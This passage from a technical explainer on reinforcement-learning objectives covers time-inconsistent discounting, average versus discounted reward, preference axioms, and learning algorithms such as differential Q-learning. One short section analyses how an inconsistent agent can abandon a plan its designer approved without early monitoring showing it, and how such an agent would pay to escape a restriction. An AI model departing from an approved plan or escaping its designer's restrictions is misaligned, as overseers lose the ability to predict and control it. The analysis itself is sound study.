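| Deadline of 10 steps | take it on step 9 | 10 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | take it on step 8 or 9 | 9 or 10 |
| Moving window of 3 steps | take it on step 2 | 0 |
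| Long-run average | every plan ties | anything, including 0 |

With a deadline of m steps, the agent waits until the last one, step m − 1, and receives m. Under discounting, postponing from step t − 1 to step t multiplies the value by 0.9(t + 1)/t. This factor is above 1 for t < 9 and exactly 1 at t = 9, so taking the reward at step 8 or step 9 gives the same value, 3.87. When the agent reaches step 8, it is still indifferent between taking 9 immediately and waiting one step for 10, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. At step 9, taking 10 is better than waiting for 11, which is worth only 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, so the agent never waits past step 9.

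The agent with the moving window starts with a sensible plan, which is to wait two steps and take 3. But on step 1 its window also covers step 3, where the prize is worth 4, so it postpones. The same thing happens on every later step, and the agent waits forever. Any window of two or more steps has this result. (With a window of one step, the agent takes 1 at once.)

The average-reward agent is indifferent among all these outcomes, as it is with the single reward in Hutter's example. Its ranking of plans never reverses, but because the outcomes tie, it too can postpone forever.

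In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) give a version with a two-step window and prizes of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, where the failure occurs even though the prizes never exceed 1. They note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, which amounts to a moving window. Serious failures seem rare in these programs, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

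Abandoning a plan can even increase an agent's total reward. As noted earlier, an agent with a moving window of two or more steps never harvests the machine, so it earns 2 per step forever. With a two-step window, its first plan was to maintain once and then harvest, which would have earned 5 in total.

### A reversal under hyperbolic discounting

An agent that weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay) can choose between a reward of 10 on step 5 and a reward of 16 on step 8.

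| Evaluated from | 10 on step 5 | 16 on step 8 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 16/9 = 1.78 | the later reward |
| Step 1 | 10/5 = 2 | 16/8 = 2 | tie |
| Step 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 16/7 = 2.29 | the earlier reward |
| Step 5 | 10/1 = 10 | 16/4 = 4 | the earlier reward |

At the start, the agent plans to wait for the reward of 16, but if it can still choose on step 5, it takes the reward of 10. Under geometric discounting, the three extra steps always multiply the later reward's weight relative to the earlier one by γ³, so at every step the agent prefers the 16 if γ is above about 0.855 and the 10 if γ is below that.

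The reversal occurs because hyperbolic discounting is steep for short delays and almost flat for long ones. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) points out that the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, while the tenth cuts it by only 1/11. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites evidence that many people choose this way, preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

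Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, looked for such changes of plan in simulated agents. On each step, an agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which took six steps in a row. They found no action that departed from the previous step's plan under geometric discounting, but all 200 actions did under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1.8. The hyperbolic agent always planned to take one more small reward and then start the long task, so it never started. Its total reward was 792, compared with 33,000 for an agent that kept working towards the larger reward.

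However, the published settings do not explain this result. Under the printed formula with κ = 1.8, starting at once is worth about 100 and starting a step later about 89, so the agent should have started immediately. The researchers also report that values of κ above 1.8 made the agent far-sighted, although a higher κ makes the discounting steeper. The run illustrates endless postponement but is weak evidence about when hyperbolic discounting causes it.

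### Which weights are consistent

Let wₖ(t) be the weight that an agent on step k gives to a reward on step t. Lattimore and Hutter allow these weights to change with the agent's age in any way. They prove that the objective is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

wₖ(t) = αₖ · w₀(t) for all t ≥ k

In other words, the weights on future rewards may all grow or shrink together, but their ratios must stay the same.

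If every future weight is multiplied by the same positive number, the score of every remaining plan is multiplied by that number too, so the ranking does not change. If instead the ratio between the weights of two dates changes, some pair of rewards on those dates will make the agent prefer one at first and the other later. In the hyperbolic example, the weight of step 8 relative to step 5 is 2/3 from step 0 and 1/4 from step 5. A reward of 10 at step 5 and a reward of 16 at step 8 are equally good when this ratio is 10/16, or 0.625, so the agent prefers the later reward at step 0 and the earlier one at step 5.

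| Objective | Weight wₖ(t) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline m | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | yes, αₖ = 1 |
| Geometric, γ above 0 | γᵗ⁻ᵏ | yes, αₖ = γ⁻ᵏ |
| Power | 1/(t + 1)² | yes, αₖ = 1 |
| Moving window of H ≥ 2 steps | 1 if t < k + H, otherwise 0 | no |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | no |

Strotz had proved the special case in which the weight depends only on the delay. If f(n) is the weight at a delay of n steps, the condition when one step passes is f(n) = α · f(n + 1) for every n, so each extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor. Among weights that shrink with delay, only geometric ones meet this condition. In Strotz's example, under a constant discount rate, 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1956 as in 1957, so a person who divides spending between them in 1956 has no reason to divide it differently a year later.

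The power weights in the table are consistent because they depend on a reward's date, not its delay. They still make the agent more far-sighted over time. On step 0 the next reward counts 1/4 as much as the present one, and on step 9 it counts about 0.83 as much. Hyperbolic weights also flatten out, but the steep part moves with the agent, so every reward gets the same extra weight when it is near.

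An agent's plan can change if γ rises during its life. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies an agent whose discount factor depends on time, so its objective differs at each step. In the growing-prize problem, an agent with γ = 0.9 plans to stop on step 8 or 9. If γ rises to 0.99 on step 5, the best stopping time becomes step 98 or 99.

Small inconsistencies cause limited losses. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from constant replanning by adding up how much the weights change from each step to the next. They measure the loss with the agent's initial weights. If a planner with γ = 0.9 ignores rewards more than 50 steps ahead, this bound is about 0.05, while the largest possible discounted total is 10. The bound does not guarantee a small loss for a moving window without discounting, because each step raises one weight from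 0 to 1.

### Agents that foresee their own reversals

Strotz describes two remedies. A person can restrict their own later choices, which he calls precommitment, or can choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out, which he calls consistent planning. In reinforcement learning, Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, distinguish three kinds of agent:

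- A resolute agent keeps using the weights it had at the start.
- A naïve agent makes a new best plan on every step and assumes that it will follow it.
- A sophisticated agent chooses its best action given what it will really do later.

An agent that weights rewards by 1/(1 + delay) can abandon its own plan. In one example, buying a gym membership gives −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits on the step after that gives 30. Going home gives 0 and ends the episode. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. On the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent prefers to go home.

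The resolute agent exercises and scores 1 by the weights at the start. The naïve agent buys the membership but goes home, and scores −1. The sophisticated agent foresees this, never buys it, and scores 0. Skalse and Abate prove that all three agents behave optimally under geometric discounting.

To work out what a sophisticated agent does, theorists treat each step's decision as the move of a separate player with its own weights. They then look for an equilibrium, a policy from which no player gains by deviating alone. The growing prize with a two-step window has two equilibria, one in which the agent takes the prize on any even step and one in which it takes the prize on any odd step. Waiting is better if the agent will take the prize on the next step. Otherwise, the next chance lies outside the window, so taking the prize now is better. The first equilibrium yields 1 and the second yields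 2, whereas the naïve agent gets nothing. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a good rule for choosing between equilibria as another reason to use consistent weights.

If the policy can depend only on the state, there may be no equilibrium without randomness. Suppose a chore gives a reward of −1 when the agent does it and −0.3 on every step it remains undone, and rewards are weighted by 1/(1 + delay). If the agent will do the chore on the next step, waiting is worth −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8, so it waits. If it will never do the chore, the weighted losses add up without limit, so it should act now. Therefore neither "always do it" nor "never do it" is an equilibrium. Doing the chore with a probability of about 7% on each step is an equilibrium, as is doing it on every twelfth step if the agent has a clock.

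Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, prove that randomised equilibria exist in a broad class of problems with infinitely many states. To compute them, they add a bonus for randomness and repeatedly update the policy in response to its own predicted future behaviour. This converges quickly when discounting is strong enough, but in a two-state example with weaker discounting it can alternate forever between two policies, even though only one equilibrium exists.

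### A designer who approved the first plan

A designer who checks the agent's plan at the start knows what the agent will do, provided that the objective is consistent and the agent's model of the environment is right. If the objective is inconsistent, the agent may not follow the plan. For example, a designer who approves "wait two steps, then take 3" gets 0 from the agent with the moving window. Early monitoring may not reveal the problem, because that agent waits on steps 0 and 1 as planned, just as the naïve gym-goer buys the membership.

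The designer can instead fix the policy computed at the start, which makes the agent resolute. Such a policy generally has to depend on elapsed time, as the best plan for a fixed deadline does. Moghimi and colleagues argue that Fedus and colleagues overlooked this in an earlier agent with hyperbolic discounting. When Moghimi and colleagues made the policy depend on elapsed time, it performed better on Atari video games.

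An agent that fixes its policy in advance can't correct it if the model turns out to be wrong. Strotz thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people do not precommit more often. An agent with a consistent objective can replan whenever its model improves and still pursue the objective the designer approved.

If the agent can interfere with the restriction, the restriction must also hold when the agent later prefers to escape it. In the choice between 10 and 16, an agent on step 0 would give up at most 0.11 of immediate reward to guarantee that it waits for the 16. On step 5, it would give up as much as 6 to be released. Strotz could not say which of a person's successive selves should prevail in such a conflict. But a designer who approved the step-0 plan has already chosen the step-0 weights, and the release is a loss under those weights.

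## Which rankings of behaviour each objective can express

A learning agent seldom finds the best policy, and sometimes it cannot carry that policy out. Training then depends on how the objective ranks the imperfect policies the agent can reach.

Naik and colleagues argue that discounting fails here, and that discounted reinforcement learning is therefore not an optimisation problem. By an optimisation problem they mean a set of candidates together with a function that gives each candidate a single number. Their argument runs as follows:

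1. In a continuing task, the usual definition calls a policy optimal under discounting if no other policy has a higher discounted total from any state. The definition compares lists of numbers, one for each state.
2. One policy may be better from some states and worse from others, and the definition then ranks neither above the other. Mathematicians call such an incomplete ranking a partial order.
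3. If the agent can represent every policy, the gaps do no harm, because one policy is best from every state at once. Large problems need function approximation, which means that a neural network or other compact formula stands in for a table of all states. The formula cannot produce every policy, and in general none of the policies it can produce is best from every state.
4. Continuing tasks of realistic size, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre, need function approximation.

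### Two rooms that look alike

A small example shows how the third step can come about. An agent moves between two rooms, each with a left and a right button. In room 1, the left button gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to room 2, while the right button gives a reward of −1 and leaves it in room 1. In room 2, the two buttons swap effects, so the right button gives 1 and moves the agent to room 1, while the left button gives −1 and leaves it in room 2. An agent that can tell the rooms apart can get a reward of 1 on every step, which is the best possible result from either room.

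Now suppose that the rooms look the same to the agent and that it has no memory. All it can choose is a probability p of pressing left, which applies in both rooms. Let x = 2p − 1. The expected reward is then x in room 1 and −x in room 2. Wherever the agent is, its next room is room 2 with probability p, so the expected reward on every later step is (1−p)x − px, or −x². The discounted totals are

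v(room 1) = x − γx²/(1−γ)

v(room 2) = −x − γx²/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.9, three choices of p compare like this:

| Chance of pressing left | Discounted total from room 1 | Discounted total from room 2 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.472 | −0.083 | **0.028** | −0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0.528 | **0.028** | −0.083 | −0.003 |

At every discount factor γ, the best p is above 1/2 when starting from room 1 and below 1/2 when starting from room 2, so no policy in the class is best from both rooms. Both values approach 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

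In *Demystifying Discounting*, a lecture on the same argument, Naik (2024) explains why the problem disappears when the agent can represent every policy. The agent can then improve its action in one state without making any other state worse. By repeating this, it reaches the optimal policy, even if many of the policies along the way cannot be ranked against each other. In the two-room example, however, any change to the agent's behaviour in room 1 also changes its behaviour in room 2.

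The third step needs the qualifier "in general" because a limited class of policies may still have a best member. If the class is finite and one policy has the highest gain from every state, that policy is also best from every state once γ is close enough to 1. In the two rooms, p can vary continuously, so some policy always has nearly the best gain and a better first reward.

### Weighting states by how often the policy visits them

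A weighted average would turn the list of values into one number. Naik and colleagues look for weights that suit a task without end, and their natural candidate is d(s), the share of time that the policy spends in state s. The score is then

V = sum over all states s of d(s) · v(s)

For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is v(s) = r(s) + γE[v(s′)]. Averaging both sides with the weights d(s) gives

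V = sum of d(s) · r(s) + γ · sum of d(s) · E[v(s′)]

The first sum is the gain g. As for the second, an agent whose state follows the long-run shares d will find its next state following them too, because these shares do not change from one step to the next. The second sum is therefore V again, and

V = g + γV, so V = g/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by V gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, whatever the discount factor. In the two rooms with p = 0.528, the agent spends 47.2% of its time in room 1, and the weighted average of 0.028 and −0.083 is −0.031. This is ten times the gain, which matches 1/(1−γ) for γ = 0.9.

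The identity also holds for other weights on future rewards if they depend only on the delay and have a finite sum, which replaces 1/(1−γ). Naik and colleagues note that it fails for hyperbolic discounting, where the sum is infinite.

### Why the discount factor still affects a greedy agent

Despite the identity, an algorithm for discounted reward does not necessarily maximise average reward. Naik and colleagues give a counterexample with a single choice. In state 0 the agent can go left, for a reward of 1 on the first step, or right, for a reward of 2 on the fifth. If both routes are five-step loops back to state 0, going left has a gain of 0.2 and going right 0.4.

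From state 0, going left is worth 1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + …, which is 1/(1−γ⁵), and going right is worth 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵). Going right is therefore better only if 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, or γ is above 0.841. This threshold depends on the length of both loops. If the left loop took three steps, its gain of 1/3 would still be below the right loop's 0.4, but the agent would need a discount factor above about 0.942 to go right.

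Standard algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the discounted value of each action and then act greedily, which means that they pick the action with the highest estimate. With two five-step loops and γ = 0.5, the scores are:

| Policy | Discounted total from state 0 | Average of the totals over the states it visits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | **1.03** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Always right | 0.13 | **0.8** | **0.4** |

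A greedy agent goes left, which is the better policy from state 0 and from every other state, since they all lead back to state 0. But its weighted average is lower because the two policies visit different states. An agent that always goes right spends its time on the right loop, where the reward of 2 gets closer with every step and the discounted total reaches 2.06 just before the reward arrives. The greedy comparison leaves out this difference because it starts both policies from the same state.

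The identity therefore applies to an algorithm that scores whole policies by V, for which γ would only be a tuning setting. In Q-learning, however, γ changes the problem the agent solves.

### The reply from a fixed start

A simple way to repair the discounted objective is to fix the probabilities of the starting states and average the values v(s) over them. Every policy then gets one number, so any two policies can be compared. Dewanto and Gallagher give this average as the objective of the discounted methods that adjust a policy's parameters directly. With those probabilities fixed, discounted reinforcement learning is an optimisation problem, even with function approximation, so the headline claim of Naik and colleagues is too strong as stated.

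Naik and colleagues reject this repair for continuing tasks. They see no reason to give the starting states special weight, since the agent may never return to them and may spend its time in very different states. In the two rooms, suppose the agent starts in room 1 and γ is 0.9. The best policy presses left with probability 0.528. Its expected reward is 0.056 on the first step and −0.003 on every later step. Its expected total is back at 0 after 19 steps and keeps falling after that.

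The designer could also choose other fixed weights. Naik and colleagues argue that this amounts to judging the agent on a different task, with the same transitions but a different start, and that someone would have to tell the agent the weights. They accept that this may be useful in some applications.

According to Dewanto and Gallagher, a policy that is best for one starting distribution under discounting may not be best for another, whereas in a unichain environment a policy with the best gain is best for every starting distribution. If the gain depends on the starting state, the average-reward score is also a list of numbers, one for each starting state, and function approximation requires weighting them, as it does for the discounted score.

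The first few steps deserve extra weight if γ reflects a real interest rate or a real chance of stopping. If γ only keeps the sum finite, the designer has no reason to sacrifice long-run reward for early reward, and the objection holds.

### Rankings that only one of the objectives can express

With a fixed start, the discounted and average-reward objectives both rank all policies. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including these two, by which rankings they can express. In the paper, an environment consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a starting distribution, but no rewards. A type of objective can express a ranking of the stationary policies if some choice of its components produces that ranking. The components are a reward function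 and a discount factor for discounting, and only a reward function for average reward. One type is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can express every ranking that the other can.

Unlike in the three-branch problem, the designer may pick any rewards that help.

The test uses whole rankings because making a single policy optimal is too easy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer who already knows the desired action in each state can assign a reward of 1 to that action and −1 to any other. Subramani and colleagues add that training often stops short of the optimal policy, in which case the ranking of the other policies determines what the agent learns.

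They prove that discounted and average reward can each express rankings that the other cannot.

**A ranking that needs the average.** An agent receives 1 per step for as long as it remains in its starting state. On each step it leaves with probability ε, which its policy determines, and after that it receives 0 forever. If ε is 0, the average reward is 1. If ε is above 0, however small, the agent is certain to leave eventually, and the average is 0. The discounted total is 1/(1 − γ(1−ε)), which changes gradually:

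| Chance of leaving per step | Average reward | Discounted total, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 99.0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 91.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 9.2 |

The average-reward ranking puts staying forever first and makes all the other policies tie. No reward function and discount factor can reproduce this ranking. Discounting makes rewards after enough steps contribute little to the score, and a small enough ε makes leaving before then very unlikely. The discounted score therefore approaches the score for staying forever (ε = 0) as ε shrinks. If all the policies with ε above 0 had the same score, staying forever would have that score too, so it could not rank first.

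This ranking suits tasks in which the agent must never leave. But a policy that leaves with probability 0.0001 stays a thousand times as long, on average, as one that leaves with probability 0.1. Both have the same average reward, although their biases differ, since the bias here is 1/ε. A learning agent that always acts with a little randomness would therefore not raise its average reward by becoming more careful. The jump also depends on the loss being permanent. If the agent could return with probability q on each step, the average would be q/(q+ε), which changes gradually too.

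Discounting can express some preferences that average reward cannot. For example, an agent can take an upper or a lower route to the same final state, where it stays forever, and the designer prefers the upper route. With discounting, a reward of 1 on the first step of the upper route and 0 everywhere else is enough to express this preference. No choice of rewards can express it under the average-reward objective, because both policies have a long-run average equal to the reward in the final state.

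Subramani and colleagues do not include a fixed deadline among their 17 types. In both examples, a fixed deadline behaves like discounting, because the total reward over h steps changes gradually with ε and counts early rewards in full.

There are some rankings that none of the three objectives can express. Suppose an agent alternates between two states, starting in either with equal probability, and can take action a or b in each. The designer wants it to use different actions in the two states but does not mind which action it uses in which state. For "a then b" to beat "a in both", b must earn more reward than a in the second state. For "b then a" to beat "b in both", a must earn more reward than b in that state, so no reward function can meet both requirements. Subramani and colleagues prove this for discounted reward, and the argument also applies to average-reward and finite-horizon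 objectives because the agent is equally likely to be in either state on every step.

More general types of objective avoid some of these limits. A function that assigns a number to each complete stream of states and actions can express every ranking that discounted or average reward can. Subramani and colleagues suspect, however, that nobody can optimise the most expressive types in general. Their results are for stationary policies, but the negative results also hold when policies can depend on the past.

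### From preferences to a discount factor

A designer could also start from preferences and ask what form a score must take to represent them. The classical result is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which concerns preferences between lotteries over outcomes. It has four axioms:

- Any two lotteries are comparable, though the comparison may be a tie.
- Preferences are transitive, so they never run in a circle.
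- If A is better than B, mixing both with the same third lottery does not change this (independence).
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).

If preferences satisfy these axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. If the outcomes are whole streams of events, the theorem provides a utility for each stream but does not break it down into rewards for single steps.

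In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) applies slightly different forms of these four axioms to pairs of a starting state and a policy, and adds three more. Under the first, policies that lead to identical behaviour are equally good. Under the second, dynamic consistency, the preference between two ways of continuing is the same just before and just after the agent's next action. Under the third, horizon continuity, the utility of following policy Π for n steps and then switching to another policy approaches the utility of following Π forever as n grows.

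Dynamic consistency produces the familiar recursive form. Once the agent has chosen action a in state s, the utility of the whole plan and the expected utility from the next state must rank all continuations in the same way. By the theorem, two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Therefore

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

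The constant R is the reward and the factor Γ is the discount factor. The axioms do not require Γ to be the same for every state and action.

Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. He assigns utilities of 50, 0 and 100 to staying on the high, middle and low path forever. Utilities for the other plans that agree with his calculations would be:

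| Current path | Jump down at once, and on to the low path | Wait one step, then do the same | Stay forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Middle | 80 | 70 | 0 |

With a fixed γ, waiting one step on the middle path is worth r + 80γ, where r is the reward for staying there. This must equal 70, so r = 70 − 80γ, and staying forever is worth (70 − 80γ)/(1−γ). The same calculation for the high path gives (60 − 70γ)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path. The high path is worth 10 less than the middle path at every discount factor, although the designer values it 50 more.

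A varying discount factor fits all the numbers. Staying on the middle path needs a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and staying on the high path needs a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5.

A fixed γ is still enough if only the best plan matters. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the best plan along with its utility from each state and after each first action. In the cliff example with γ = 0.9, these rewards reverse the order of the high and middle paths. The reversal doesn't affect an agent that finds the best plan, but an agent that can only choose between staying on the high path and staying on the middle path would choose the wrong one.

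Pitis allows Γ to exceed 1 in places, provided that later rewards eventually shrink. Earlier theorists ruled this out by imagining the same step repeated forever, which would make the utility grow without limit. He replies that many such repetitions are impossible. For example, a chess player cannot make the same opening move on every turn.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach a similar formula from preferences between lotteries over finite histories. Besides the four classical axioms they need only one more, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends only on t. They prove that the five axioms hold exactly when

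u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The multiplier γ(t) determines the type of objective. A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and 1 on every step gives the plain total. A value of 1 on every step before the last and 0 on the last gives a deadline, provided the history includes a clock. When γ(t) is 1, a person facing a coin toss between a good history and a bad one does not care which of the two a given extra step would delay. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* stresses that the plain total is a special case that needs a further axiom, additivity. Without that axiom, a designer has to supply a multiplier as well as a reward for each step.

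### The axiom that average reward breaks

Average reward violates horizon continuity, one of Pitis's axioms. In the repairable machine, always maintaining has a gain of 2 and always harvesting has a gain of 1.5. An agent that maintains for n steps and then harvests at every opportunity has a gain of 1.5 for every finite n, because the first n steps do not affect the long-run average. The gain therefore does not approach 2 as n grows.

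The other six axioms hold, at least for policies whose average reward converges. Average reward also fits the recursive formula, with R = 0 and Γ = 1 everywhere, since the gain from a state equals the expected gain from the next state. The formula then holds but is of little use to a designer, because it no longer contains the rewards.

Criteria that use the bias to break ties violate continuity as well. Suppose A has a gain of 1, while B and C both have a gain of 0 and have biases of 10 and 0 respectively. Then A is better than B, and B is better than C. Any mixture of A and C that includes A with positive probability has a positive gain and is therefore better than B, while C alone is worse than B, so no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

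Bowling and colleagues nevertheless count average reward among the objectives their theorem covers. They rank one policy at least as high as another if its expected total over n steps is at least as high for all sufficiently large n. With γ(t) = 1, a policy with a higher gain always ranks higher.

But the comparison differs from the average-reward ranking. It ranks the upper route to the final state higher if that route yields 1 more reward, although the gains are equal. It can also fail to rank two policies at all. Repeating rewards of 2, 0 give totals of 2, 2, 4, 4, while rewards of 1.5 followed by 1 on every later step give totals of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5. The policy with the larger total changes at every step, whereas the average-reward objective ranks the two equally.

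Using the average reward per step as the utility of a finite history violates temporal γ-indifference. Two one-step histories with rewards of 4 and 2 have averages that differ by 2. Adding a step with reward 0 at the start lowers the averages to 2 and 1, which halves the difference. For two nine-step histories, one with a reward of 4 at every step and the other with 2, the same extra step reduces the difference only from 2 to 1.8. The multiplier depends on the length of the history after the extra step, so no single γ(t) fits both cases.

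*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates the axioms in this theorem from the assumptions that connect them to policies. One of these assumptions is that preferences between policies follow from preferences between finite outcomes. A strict average-reward preference conflicts with this assumption regardless of the axioms. If no finite stretch of reward matters to a designer, the designer considers all finite histories equally good, so preferences between those histories give no basis for ranking policies.

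## Algorithms for average and discounted reward

The choice of objective also changes the calculation that a learning agent makes after each step. Q-learning, introduced by Christopher Watkins in 1989, needs no model of the environment. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state and action, which estimates the discounted total if the agent takes action a in state s and the best actions after that. When the agent receives reward r and lands in state s′, the algorithm computes an error δ and corrects one estimate:

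δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

The first two terms of δ are a new estimate of the action's value, and the third is the old one. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one, and small steps average out random outcomes.

The average-reward version drops γ and subtracts ĝ, a running estimate of the gain:

δ = r − ĝ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

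Q(s, a) now estimates a total of rewards measured against the gain, as the bias does. Without the subtraction, the estimates would grow forever.

### Learning the gain

Schwartz published the first algorithm of this kind, R-learning, in 1993. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) describes R-learning as moving ĝ towards r + max Q(s′, ·) − max Q(s, ·), but only when the agent takes the action it currently rates best.

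The repairable machine shows why this restriction is needed. Its gain is 2, and a good machine is worth 2 more than a ruined one. Maintaining gives 2 + 0 = 2, which equals the gain. Harvesting gives 3 − 2 = 1, so including exploratory harvests would make ĝ too low.

Mahadevan (1996), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found R-learning quite sensitive to how the agent explores. It could get stuck cycling through inferior behaviour, although with careful tuning it outperformed Q-learning in both of his test domains.

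Differential Q-learning, published by Wan, Naik and Sutton in 2021, updates ĝ after every step, using the same error δ:

ĝ ← ĝ + η · α · δ

Here η is a positive constant. Exploratory actions do not bias the estimates because, once the estimates are correct, δ averages zero for every action. For example, if maintaining has the value 0, then harvesting has −1 and repairing has −2, and δ for a harvest is 3 − 2 − 2 − (−1) = 0.

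The table shows both algorithms on the same four steps. All estimates start at 0, with α = 1/2, η = 1 and, for Q-learning, γ = 0.9.

| Action | Reward | Q-learning: error, new estimate | Differential: error, new estimate | New ĝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 |
| Harvest | 3 | 3, 1.5 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| Repair | 0 | 1.35, 0.675 | −1, −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Maintain | 2 | 2.35, 2.175 | 0.5, 1.25 | 1.75 |

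In the last row, for example, the differential error is 2 − 1.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. (R-learning would leave ĝ alone at the harvest, because maintaining had the higher estimate at that point.)

Q-learning's estimates are still far from the correct discounted values, which are 20 for maintaining, 19.2 for harvesting and 18 for repairing. The differential estimates are converging to 5/3, 2/3 and −1/3, with ĝ = 2. The optimality equation fixes only the differences between these three values, so their common offset is set by the updates. Each update changes ĝ by η times the change in Q, which keeps ĝ equal to η times the sum of all the estimates.

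If actions last different lengths of time, the algorithm subtracts the estimated reward rate ĝ times the action's duration from its reward, so a slow action has to earn more. Shtossel and colleagues propose estimating the reward rate with a modified harmonic mean of the rates of individual actions. This can change the objective. For example, if one action earns 1 in one unit of time and another earns 9 in three units, their rates are 1 and 3. Together they earn 10 in four units, or 2.5 per unit, but the harmonic mean of their rates is 1.5.

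### Why the average-reward update is not a contraction

If every estimate is too high by 10, a discounted update with γ = 0.9 reduces the error to 9. The average-reward update has no γ, so adding a constant to every estimate adds the same constant to the result, and the error stays at 10. Chen, Chen and colleagues note in *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) that the average-reward update is therefore not a contraction under any norm (a standard measure of the size of an error).

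An error that is the same in every state does not affect which action looks best, so an algorithm can remove it. Relative value iteration, which requires a model, subtracts the value of one reference state after each update. For the repairable machine, ordinary updates from 0 give the good and ruined states the values 3 and 0, then 5 and 3, then 7 and 5, and both values keep growing by 2 per update. If the algorithm subtracts the good state's value after each update, the values become 0 and −3, then stay at 0 and −2. The amount it subtracts, 3 at first and 2 from then on, converges to the gain. RVI Q-learning does the same from experience instead of a model. Differential Q-learning is closely related, but it replaces the reference value with η times the sum of all the estimates.

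Theorists therefore measure errors by their span, the largest error minus the smallest. But a single update may not reduce the span either. Suppose an agent alternates between a state that gives a reward of 2 and one that gives 0. The gain is 1, and the first state's relative value is 1 higher than the second's. Relative value iteration starting from 0 estimates this difference as 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, so the span of the error stays at 1.

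Chen and colleagues break such cycles with a "lazy" version of the problem, in which the agent stays where it is with probability 1/2 on each step, whatever action it chooses. This leaves the gain and the best policies unchanged. In the example, the estimated difference becomes 2 after one update and stays there, and halving it at the end gives the right answer. In larger problems, even a lazy update may not reduce the span at once, so the researchers construct another measure that also accounts for errors several steps ahead, and prove that every lazy update shrinks it. Their proof assumes that the agent can reach one particular state from every state under every policy.

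### Reward centering

An agent can also subtract the average reward while keeping γ. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the formula that splits a discounted value into g/(1−γ), the bias and a small remainder. When the gain g is the same in every state, the first term does not affect the choice of action, but it makes up most of each value the algorithm has to learn. For the machine with γ = 0.99, maintaining is worth 200 and harvesting 199.02, so the agent has to detect a difference of 0.98 between two estimates that both start at 0.

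Subtracting the gain from every reward removes the large term. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loop of three states, A, B and C. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two steps give 0, so the gain is 1.

| Discount factor | Ordinary values of A, B, C | Centered values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
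| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

The centered values barely change with γ, so the researchers suggest that an agent could start with a low discount factor and raise it during training without relearning its estimates from scratch.

The simplest way to estimate the gain is to keep a running average of the rewards. This fails if the agent explores with one policy while learning about another, because the average then estimates the gain of the exploring policy. In one test, the exploring policy earned about 0.5 per step and the policy under evaluation earned 0.25. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.25 in the gain shifts every value by 0.25/0.01 = 25. Naik and colleagues therefore update the estimate with the TD error δ, as in differential Q-learning. At γ = 1, their algorithm is identical to differential Q-learning.

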